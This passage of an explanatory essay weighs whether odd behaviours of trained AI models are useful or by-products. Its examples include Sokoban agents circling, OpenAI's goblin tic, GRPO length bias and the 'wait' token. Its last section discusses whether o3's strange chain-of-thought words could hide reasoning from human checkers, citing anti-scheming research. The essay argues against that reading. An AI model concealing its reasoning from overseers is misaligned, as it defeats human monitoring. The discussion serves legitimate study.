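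A smaller recurrent network, which runs a single layer once per step, is a better comparison because it has a memory. It also circles mostly at the start of levels, and thinking steps removed about 60% of those circles. The researchers take the lower figure to mean that more of its circles are accidental.

### Five tests and what each can show

The Sokoban studies suggest five tests that researchers could apply to other unplanned behaviours.

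| Test | Result that suggests useful work | Sense of "for" it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The behaviour occurs when its supposed effect would help | Neither causal role nor reinforced effect on its own | Many other things may change at the same time |
| Need | It is more common when the model lacks what it is thought to supply | Neither on its own | A symptom of the shortage would show the same pattern |
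| Removal | The model does worse when the behaviour is prevented | Causal role | The intervention may do harm of its own |
| Substitution | The behaviour stops, and performance holds up, when the model gets the same thing by other means | Causal role, if other evidence shows that the thing supplied is useful | A symptom of the shortage would also stop |
| Changed incentives | Training with different costs or rewards changes the behaviour as predicted | Reinforced effect | Retraining can change other abilities too |

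The first four methods can all use a finished model, so they reveal little about why training kept the behaviour. A habit may have become useful only later, like the tutor's second pass, which taught students to check their work. Changing the incentives gives better evidence about why training kept the behaviour, but it shows what happened in the new training runs and only suggests what happened in the original one.

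A behaviour that fails the substitution test may once have been useful. The tutor kept doing every sum twice after it got a calculator, because the habit didn't depend on whether mistakes were still likely. The test works well in Sokoban because the circling depends on the state of the plan, so it can stop without further training.

None of the five tests shows that the behaviour serves a goal of the model's own. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether the Sokoban agent was in the middle of a circle. It reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes, and they conclude that the network does not represent whether it is circling. They later found that the parts of the network that hold its plan also don't take into account the penalty for each step. Training could therefore have favoured circles because their benefit outweighed the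 penalty for the extra steps, without the network itself comparing the two. The researchers call the circles "deliberate", which claims more than the evidence supports.

### Why removal can mislead

The most direct test seems to be removing the behaviour and seeing what the model can no longer do. However, the intervention can also put the network in conditions it wasn't trained on, so a failure may be due to that disturbance rather than the loss of the behaviour.

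This happened in the Sokoban work when the researchers first tried to edit the plan by adding a fixed amount to the hidden state. The agent began to choose moves at random. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that all the agent's play depended on the edited numbers. The later edits succeeded because they changed the hidden state as little as possible.

Taufeeque and colleagues took similar care in their 2025 removal test. They sorted the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, into 59 that carry the plan and 37 that do not. They then erased only what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board, because setting a channel permanently to zero would have produced states unlike any in training. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the plan channels and by 10.5% with the others.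 Doing the same to a random 37 of the plan channels, to match the number of other channels, still lowered the rate by 41.3%. The number of channels disrupted therefore can't explain most of the difference.

This test shows that remembering the plan is useful, but it doesn't show that walking in circles is. A removal test for the circles would need similar controls. Forcing the agent to move on could make it fail because the forced move was bad, even if the time spent circling was of no use to it. Researchers could measure the effect of forcing a move by forcing the same number of moves when the agent was not about to circle. The same problem arises when researchers stop a language model from writing "wait" in its reasoning.

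### Exploration loops in ForageWorld

A study of simulated foraging shows how much remains uncertain without a substitution test. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid with predators and patches of food that run out. The agents see only the area around them. In a new arena, they first walk in loops out from the starting point and back, each in a new direction. Later they move more directly between the patches they have found. They are rewarded for staying healthy, fed and rested, with no bonus for exploring. In an article of the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they had not expected such an orderly strategy.

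The agent loops while the arena is unfamiliar, when it has the most to learn. Networks without recurrence performed much worse, which shows that memory is useful but not that the loops are. The researchers could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state, which they interpret as a sign of planning. As in Sokoban, though, being able to read such information does not show that the agent uses it.

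The ability to track position was also partly planned. The researchers had given the network a second training objective, to report where it was relative to its starting point. When they retrained it without this objective, they could no longer predict positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Position tracking therefore probably contributed to the agents' success, but the retraining may have changed other things as well.

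Giving an agent the information it may get from its loops could help show what the loops are for. If they serve to find food, an agent that has learned to read maps should loop less when given a map of the food patches. The researchers also suggest that agents may return to the starting point to get their bearings. If so, agents given a reliable signal of their position should return less often but still explore.

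## Rewarded behaviour that is of no use

Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the Sokoban agent's circles were useful, and most of their evidence supports this. Looking for a use is risky, though, because an inventive observer can think of one for almost any habit. Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused evolutionary biologists of inventing purposes in this way in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They took the word "spandrel" from architecture, and biologists now use it for by-products.

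### Spandrels and invented purposes

A dome that rests on rounded arches leaves a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, wherever two of the arches meet. St Mark's in Venice has four spandrels under its central dome. Mosaicists put an evangelist in the upper part of each, and below him a man pouring water, who stands for one of the four biblical rivers. The spandrels exist because the builders wanted a dome on arches, though the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

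A by-product in a trained model is a behaviour that didn't help with the task but that training kept because it accompanied something that earned a reward. Gould and Lewontin describe the biological equivalent as a "correlated consequence of selection directed elsewhere". For example, breeding mice for body size alone also changes their brain size. A by-product can later become useful, as the spandrels did when artists decorated them. It then has a causal role, but this role doesn't explain why it exists.

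Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists rarely considered this possibility. If one purpose for a trait turned out to be wrong, biologists proposed another, and they accepted a story because it was plausible. In a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds, D. P. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive the first time, towards both the dummy and their own mates. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival while the rival could still father the eggs. Gould and Lewontin thought the males might have recognised the dummy on its later appearances. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not.

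Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed that many such stories lacked support, but defended the search for purposes. Scientists in every field try a second hypothesis when the first fails, and asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Most claims about purpose are also falsifiable. If fleas' bristles are adapted to the hair of their hosts, unrelated fleas on the same host should have similar bristles. They often do, and a specialist can correctly describe some features of an unfamiliar flea's host from the flea alone.

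Mayr concluded that biologists should attribute a trait to chance only after explanations by selection have failed, because nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* calls the policy of looking for adaptations first "methodological adaptationism". Mayr rejected the separate claim that selection is enough to explain most traits.

This policy is less compelling for trained models. Biologists can't go back and record which traits helped each ancestor to reproduce, but a company can store every rollout with its score. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a habit is a by-product. If it is, rollouts with the habit should score higher on average, but removing only the habit from an answer should not change its score.

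### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists have also argued about whether rewards can establish a useless habit by luck. In B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), hungry pigeons got five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed routines so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

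Skinner's explanation was chance reinforcement, as with the idle phrase in a small GRPO group. A bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, so it does that more often and is more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. These habits can last long after the food stops. After Skinner switched off the feeder, one bird that had learned to hop from foot to foot hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped.

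In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between food deliveries. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or did other things, depending on the bird. These activities rarely coincided with food, so food is unlikely to have reinforced them. As the next delivery approached, nearly all the birds came to peck at the feeder wall, which is hard to explain by accidental reinforcement of each bird separately.

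Timberlake and Lucas used Skinner's timings in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985) and saw no such pecking, but their birds behaved almost identically too. Within two days they were bobbing and stepping along the feeder wall. When the feeder was in the middle of a large chamber's floor, pigeons circled instead, much as they do when they forage on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas conclude that frequent food brings out feeding behaviour typical of the species. On this account, the pigeons' rituals are more like inherited behaviour in a model than like a phrase that became common by luck.

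Skinner was not persuaded, and in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Upon Further Reflection* he insists that he repeated the demonstration many times and that nobody could predict what form a bird's ritual would take. The later experiments deserve more weight because they recorded behaviour far more systematically, but Timberlake and Lucas accept that their first experiment does not rule out some contribution from accidental rewards.

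Researchers could make the same comparison with language models by training several copies from the same starting point with different random draws. If a habit arose by chance, the copies should develop different habits. If they all develop the same one, it probably comes from something they share, such as the base model or the reward.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a useless habit whose training history the company could examine. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

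The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions ask for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. However, the instructions alone might explain the difference, since a model trying to sound like a playful nerd may well bring up fantasy creatures.

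The company then looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

This comparison rules out the possibility that goblins merely appeared in tasks with generous scoring. It does not show that the creatures themselves raised the scores, since answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and rescoring them, but it does not report doing so.

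OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. To explain this, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If mentions tripled in Nerdy answers, for example, they roughly tripled in ordinary answers too, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones. This is plausible because the same network produces both, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can do so in the other.

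Reused outputs could then spread the habit further, because developers sometimes fine-tune a model on text that earlier models wrote. If reinforcement has made a tic more common in that text, the new model can learn it by imitation before its own reinforcement begins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were justified. OpenAI does not say how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from direct transfer.

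### What the repairs changed

OpenAI made four changes, which acted at different points:

| Change | What it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The instructions that drew out most of the goblins | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | What later training reinforces | Too late for GPT-5.5 |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | What later models imitate | Too late for GPT-5.5 |
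| Telling GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures | What the model writes in one product | Discourages the habit without removing it from the model |

About two thirds of the goblin mentions appeared in the Nerdy setting, so retiring it could have removed them without any change to the model. The drop in GPT-5.4 therefore did not mean that the underlying tendency had gone. GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

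The fourth change was a patch, an instruction not to mention creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to what the user asked, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction. Removing the reward and filtering the data are more likely to be lasting fixes because they address the sources OpenAI identified, but the company gives no results from a model trained after both changes.

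Critics asked why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. OpenAI says it rewarded them unknowingly, and the parts of the Nerdy instructions that it quotes do not mention any. One reader suspected the influence of a popular blogger who had called GPT-5 his "Research Goblin", but dropped the idea after learning that people had noticed the goblins months before that post. The reward may have reflected an association between nerds and fantasy games, or a few early goblins may have appeared in high-scoring answers by chance. Until the cause is known, another reward for playfulness could favour a different word.

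### What the goblins are for

The designers did not intend the goblins. They wanted playful language, and creatures were one form it happened to take.

OpenAI does not report testing whether replacing the word "goblin" in Nerdy answers changes their score. If the replacement lowers the score, the goblins have a reinforced effect, and if the score stays the same, they are by-products of other playful features. The difference matters for repairs, because a by-product could continue to spread even if OpenAI corrected how the reward treats creature words, as long as goblins still tended to appear in the most playful answers.

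The goblins in ordinary answers are easier to classify. They are by-products of training for another setting. The Nerdy reward was never applied to ordinary answers, so training did not select the goblins for any effect on ordinary readers. In GPT-5.5, the habit is probably also partly an inherited behaviour, since the model's fine-tuning data contained it.

Mentioning a goblin may have a causal role in a Nerdy conversation, where it can help the answer sound playful. OpenAI concedes that a single mention could be charming. But goblins don't seem to improve advice about code. OpenAI's investigation gives no evidence that mentioning them is one of the model's own goals, because a learned preference for certain words would explain all the results.

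### Longer answers that looked like better thinking

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that R1-Zero's answers may have grown longer partly because GRPO's loss formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. Unlike the goblins, which were obviously odd, the longer answers looked like progress, and researchers often took them as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

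In the earlier example, two of the eight answers are correct and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose two of the wrong answers have the same first 199 tokens. One then ends with a stop token, and the other rambles on to 2,000 tokens.

| | Stops at 200 tokens | Continues to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Push on each token in GRPO | −0.0029 | −0.00029 |
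| Push on each token with a fixed divisor of 2,000 and no division by the standard deviation | −0.000125 | −0.000125 |

GRPO gives a penalised answer the same total penalty whatever its length, so each extra token reduces the penalty on all the others. At the 200th token, it discourages both stopping and continuing, but stopping ten times as strongly. If the two were equally likely before, continuing becomes more likely, even though it had no effect on the reward.

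The opposite happens with correct answers, where short ones are reinforced more strongly per token than long ones. GRPO therefore encourages a model to write short answers when it is right and long ones when it is wrong. Correctness isn't certain in advance, but a difficult question or a confused start may predict it well enough for the model to learn when to write more.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides every answer's contribution by the same constant. It also omits dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. In the example, stopping and carrying on now get equal pushes, which cancel if the two were equally likely.

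To test the correction, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with the corrected formula, Dr. GRPO. In both cases, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after improvement had slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter without reducing accuracy.

This experiment is a version of the changed-incentives test from the Sokoban study. The result suggests that much of the extra length in wrong answers came from the formula and was of no use. But the experiment changed two parts of the formula at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Answers also grew at first under the corrected formula, so the length bias can't explain all of the growth.

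The same bias may have affected studies that seemed to confirm the original interpretation. Some researchers had reproduced the growth with PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by answer length. But Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source versions of PPO and found that the code in all five does divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from the first stage of training, where it does no harm because every piece of text has the same length. They also trained a Llama model that had received extra mathematical text. With GRPO, its answers grew longer as its accuracy improved, which could easily have been mistaken for learning to think at length, but with Dr. GRPO they grew much less.

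### How much of the growth is useful

Later papers agree on the direction of the bias but not on its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a related training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that because difficult questions produce more wrong attempts, they push a model towards longer answers until it can solve most of them.

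*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect fairly small in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but finds a stronger effect in a later algorithm, GSPO. The contributions balance in GRPO because the advantages in a group add up to zero, but the opposing pushes may act at different points. Once an answer is past recovery, every continuation is wrong, so only the push towards length applies. Wrong answers could therefore get longer while average length changes little, which would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that the correction shortened wrong answers.

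Corrections may also be incomplete. DAPO gives every token in all the answers equal weight, but *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as only partial remedies, and says that models trained with current methods still tend to write more than they need to. The bias seems to affect accuracy less than it affects length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones and found the same pattern of performance whether or not the formula contained the length bias.

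The long wrong answers are an unusual kind of useless behaviour. Their reward was zero whatever their length, so length has no reinforced effect as defined here. It also did not accompany anything that earned a reward, so "by-product" fits only loosely. It is closer to a spandrel in the literal sense, because it results from how the developers constructed the training. On Garson's broader theory, one could argue that length does have a function, since it helped those answers persist by diluting their penalty, though that function would not benefit anyone who wants a correct answer.

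The growth that remains after the correction is a better candidate for useful thinking because it accompanies rising reward, but this is only a correlation. Liu and colleagues examined R1-Zero's answers to 500 mathematics questions and found more self-reflection than in the base model, but answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Reflection may still help, since a model may reflect most on the questions it finds hardest. A fairer test would take several attempts at the same question, stop some early and let others continue from the same point. If the extra reasoning is useful, the attempts that continue should reach the correct answer more often.

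## Rival explanations of odd words in models' reasoning

The word "wait" is the best-known sign that a reasoning model is reflecting on its work. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero wrote "wait" and similar words several times more often as training went on, and many people took this for an "aha moment" in which the model had learned to reconsider its steps. The word could have spread for at least three reasons. The model may write it after noticing a mistake. Writing it may make the model go back and check, whether or not anything is wrong. Or the word may have no effect, and have spread because it occurred in answers that scored well.

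A rising count fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires tests where their predictions differ. Kou and colleagues, who set out these explanations, suggest some. If the word marks mistakes, it should follow real mistakes more reliably as it becomes more common, and inserting it after a correct step should change little. If it triggers checks, inserting it should make the model revise steps that were right. If it has no effect, inserting or deleting it should not change how the model continues.

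### Where "wait" comes from

If reinforcement training produces "wait" because the word helps, it should appear in models whose base never used it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 zero-RL runs from such bases, all Qwen or Mistral models, and counted the word in answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below their threshold of 0.05 per thousand tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

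These gains probably overstate how much reasoning the models learned. The base model that scores 10.8% with one prompt template scores 35.8% with another, so part of the improvement may come from getting used to the format. But the argument depends only on models ending up good at mathematics without the word, and many do. They did not replace it with "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" either.

The exception is General-Reasoner, a run that started from a small Qwen3 base model. The base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base already had a latent habit of doing this, because Qwen's developers had used more reasoning and synthetic text in one stage of its pretraining. However, Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on the same base ended below the threshold, so the base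 can't be the whole explanation.

By contrast, 13 of 14 models used the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces (recorded chains of thought), although their base models had not. OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest case because its developers released versions from every stage of training. The word occurred about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage with a more selective mix of text that in this case included reasoning traces. The comparison leaves little doubt that OLMo-3 inherited the word, although it identifies only the training stage and not the particular documents. R1-Zero is not among the 18 runs, and the rise during its training does not show whether its base already used the word.

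Reinforcement can raise or lower how often a model writes "wait" if it already did so before training. Zero-RL on the finished OLMo-3 base raised the rate from about 5 per thousand tokens to 12.7. Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from a reference copy. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by that point.

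In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences open with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens, and then applied GRPO. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in three million tokens of output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so the training might have penalised the word indirectly by penalising long answers. But the word also nearly disappeared when the limit was much higher.

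The planted "wait" only opened sentences in solutions that were already correct, so it may never have led to a check. The model might have kept using a "wait" that it had learned together with real corrections. Still, if the word by itself helped with mathematics, all these recipes should have reinforced it.

### Could reinforcement have added something else?

A model's words are a crude guide to what goes on inside it, and there is some evidence that reinforcement produces new internal features. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. They then trained separate copies on the easy, medium and hard problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tracked changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that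 breaks internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

The paper calls a feature "emerging" if it became more closely associated with reasoning words during training on one group of problems but not on the others. Training on easy problems produced 5 such features, medium ones 4 and hard ones 35. The paper concludes that hard problems can induce "qualitatively new" features, which would count against the view that reinforcement only rearranges what the base model already had.

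The method can't establish that the features are new, though. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a model that had finished reinforcement training, then applied it to other stages of training. A feature whose score rises may have already existed and only become more active or more specialised. The features also did little for accuracy. The copy trained on hard problems averaged 30.9% over five mathematics tests, compared with 36.7% for one trained on everything. The features strengthened in the hard-problem copy included some for typesetting subscripts and for the letters that label points in a diagram.

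Rising accuracy can also mislead. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward didn't depend on whether an answer was right. Kou and colleagues cite this work for the view that the gains depend on behaviour the base model already had. When rewards are random, correct answers earn nothing extra, so a habit can't spread by making answers correct. A run with random rewards would therefore be a useful control for "wait". If the word became more common there too, its spread would need another explanation.

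### Does "wait" follow mistakes?

Kou and colleagues tested the connection between "wait" and errors by planting errors. For each problem, they prepared the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic mistake. The model continued both, and they recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate H is the share of faulty beginnings after which "wait" appeared, and the false-alarm rate F is the same share for correct beginnings.

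Neither rate is informative without the other, since a model that wrote "wait" after everything would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory combines them in a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the word is equally common after correct and faulty steps, d′ is 0. A second measure, the criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], falls as the model writes the word more readily after both kinds of step.

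| OLMo-3, "wait" only | Before zero-RL | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After training, "wait" was a better sign of a mistake (d′ rose), but the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong. The researchers had predicted that these false alarms would rise and d′ would not, which would have suggested that the word was losing its meaning through overuse. On one problem, the base model used the word 10 times and the final model 36 times in a solution of similar length. The final model's examples include "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

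Even if "wait" becomes a better sign of a mistake after training, a reader who treats every "wait" as evidence of an error can still be wrong most of the time. In the test, half the beginnings contained a mistake. If instead one step in twenty were mistaken, and the word followed steps at the rates in the table, about 11% of its appearances before training would follow a mistake, compared with 13% after training.

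The increase in d′ counts against "wait" being pure noise, because a word that spread by luck would not be expected to become a better indicator of mistakes. It does not show that reinforcement favoured the word because it indicated mistakes. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52% to 85% in the same training. If the model became better at noticing errors and kept reacting to them in the same way, "wait" would follow errors more reliably without any selection for the word itself.

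The pattern isn't general either. OLMo-3's developers also made two "Think" versions, which they fine-tuned on worked examples before reinforcement. With all revision words counted together, d′ rose slightly during reinforcement in the smaller Think model, from 0.82 to 1.02, and fell in the larger one, from 0.97 to 0.86.

To test whether "wait" triggers checks, Kou and colleagues inserted it after correct steps and compared its effect with that of a neutral "Next". A language model judged whether each continuation revised the step. It found revisions after 20.8% of the inserted "waits" and 5.5% of the "Nexts" in the final zero-RL model, and after 11.7% and 5.0% in the base model. The effect seems to have grown with training, but it isn't specific to "wait", since "Hold on" worked about as well.

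The judge was also unreliable, catching only about a quarter of the revisions in a sample labelled by human experts. The researchers had planned another measure that needed no judge, a program that checked whether a number in the last step changed. It found no difference between "Wait" and "Next", but only 5 of the 50 flagged changes they examined seemed to be real. They reasonably call the insertion test inconclusive, so the trigger account is still possible for this model.

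### Banning the word

A more practical test is to stop models from writing "wait" and see whether they do worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, drew up a list of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and "check". Whenever a model was about to choose its next token, they lowered the scores of these words so far that it practically never drew one. Some results from the AIME competition are:

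| Model | AIME year | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

Accuracy rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of two percentage points over five runs is only three answers out of 150. The drop in reasoning length is much clearer. Shorter reasoning may even have helped accuracy slightly, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if the reasoning reached 32,768 tokens without finishing.

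*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result for a much smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Discouraging eight such words shortened answers by about 1,000 tokens, with little loss of accuracy at any of five levels of difficulty. Inserting a single "wait" raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions, so once a model has used the word, it can repeat it for reasons unrelated to mistakes.

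Something like this may have happened in OLMo-3. During zero-RL, doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" grew to almost twice their original share of the model's "waits". When tokens were sampled less randomly, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit. Error-checking is unlikely to explain most of those "waits".

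Banning the words did not stop reflection, however. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-32B, without using any of the 17 words, still noticed that one root of an equation was invalid and rejected it. Their test therefore shows that models can largely do without the words, but not that they can do without checking. When they instead used a prompt to make QwQ skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7%, though they also gave it a smaller token budget.

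The words may matter more in other tasks. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, the ban lowered the accuracy of a model called Kimi-VL from 34.8% to 27.5% while shortening its reasoning by 60%. But like any removal test, a ban on 17 words, including ordinary ones such as "but" and "now", can do damage of its own, so the drop in accuracy does not show that "wait" in particular was useful.

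The report account fits these results best. If the model detects mistakes by other means and "wait" is only a report of them, the word can follow errors reliably and still be easy to do without. But the evidence for these two points comes from different models. Kou and colleagues found the closer link between "wait" and errors in OLMo-3 after zero-RL, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested on AIME had a different training history. It would be considerably better to run both tests on one model.

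### An old word in a new use

In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the term "exaptation" for a useful trait that natural selection did not shape for its present use. Feathers, for instance, may have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. The term also covers by-products that later become useful.

The word "wait" may be an exaptation. Models first learn it by imitating text, regardless of whether it helps them reach the right answer. If later reinforcement kept it because it led the model to catch mistakes, the word would have gained a reinforced effect that it lacked at first. The evidence for this is thin. OLMo-3's "wait" follows errors more closely after zero-RL, but an exaptation must be useful, and nobody has shown that the word helps to correct those errors.

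The idea is still useful, because talk of an "aha moment" confuses the question of where the word came from with the question of what it does now. Kou and colleagues have largely answered the first question for open models, but the second is still unanswered.

### Six explanations for o3's vocabulary

A reader can make sense of "wait", but OpenAI's o3, a successor to the o1 models, sometimes wrote chains of thought that make little sense. One passage contains the words "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and others repeat "disclaim" or "vantage" more than ten times. The passages come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues, who studied o3's reasoning in tests of covert misbehaviour.

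In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) lists six explanations for the odd words. Many people had assumed that reinforcement was pushing the model towards a private language, and 1a3orn argues that they settled on one or two explanations too soon. All six can be partly true, but each leads to a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | How the odd text arises | What it predicts |
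|---|---|---|
| Better language | The new words let the model think more efficiently | Removing them does great harm; word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages |
| By-product | The words happened to follow good reasoning in answers that scored well | Removing them does little or no harm; they have few causal links to the rest of the reasoning |
| Context refresh | Filler gets the model out of a rut | Removing it does some harm; it comes in long stretches, and less often in models that can use tools |
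| Concealment | The model hides its thoughts from human readers | It is more common where people are likely to be checking, and rarer in models trained only on mathematics |
| Drift | Nothing keeps the model's language stable | Penalising odd language in training costs no performance |
| Conflicting tendencies | Two learned routines are active at once and interfere | It appears on unusual questions and does not increase greatly during training |

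In the by-product explanation, training reinforces odd words because they happened to appear in successful attempts, like the idle phrase in a group of GRPO answers. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks from a winning match. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, Schoen quotes a passage from Meta's report on its code-writing model CWM which suggests that this can happen on a large scale. Gibberish became rarer early in CWM's reinforcement training because it usually lowered the reward, but it could increase later, after some gibberish attempts had succeeded.

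Context refresh is the least obvious of the six explanations. A model's next token depends heavily on the recent text, so a model that has tried the same failing approach several times is likely to try it again. A few hundred meaningless tokens push that text further back. In one of o3's transcripts, the repetitions end with a remark about going insane and "Let's step back", after which the reasoning becomes orderly again. If such breaks make success more likely, training will reinforce them even though they contain no reasoning.

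The law in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. It gives the frequency f of a language's r-th most common word as

f(r) = C / (r + b)^a

where C, b and a are constants for the language. A strange vocabulary that broke this law would be unlikely to be a language. One that obeyed it would prove much less, because even random typing, with the space bar dividing the letters into words, produces a distribution of roughly this kind. Counts of a few striking words can't decide the matter in either case.

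### What the word counts rule out

Such counts are more useful as evidence against the idea that models use odd words to conceal their reasoning. According to figures from Schoen and colleagues that 1a3orn uses, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text, but only 6,943 times as frequent in tests of the model's alignment, where it had more to hide. A model that used the word to deceive its readers should have used it more in the alignment tests, unless it had learned to be obscure everywhere to avoid giving itself away.

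The large multiples need careful interpretation because they depend on how rare each word is elsewhere. If "marinade" occurred once in ten million words of ordinary text, 8,344 times that rate would still be only about once in 1,200 words. But the odd words appeared in more than a few unusual transcripts, and "overshadow" reached about 60,000 times its usual frequency.

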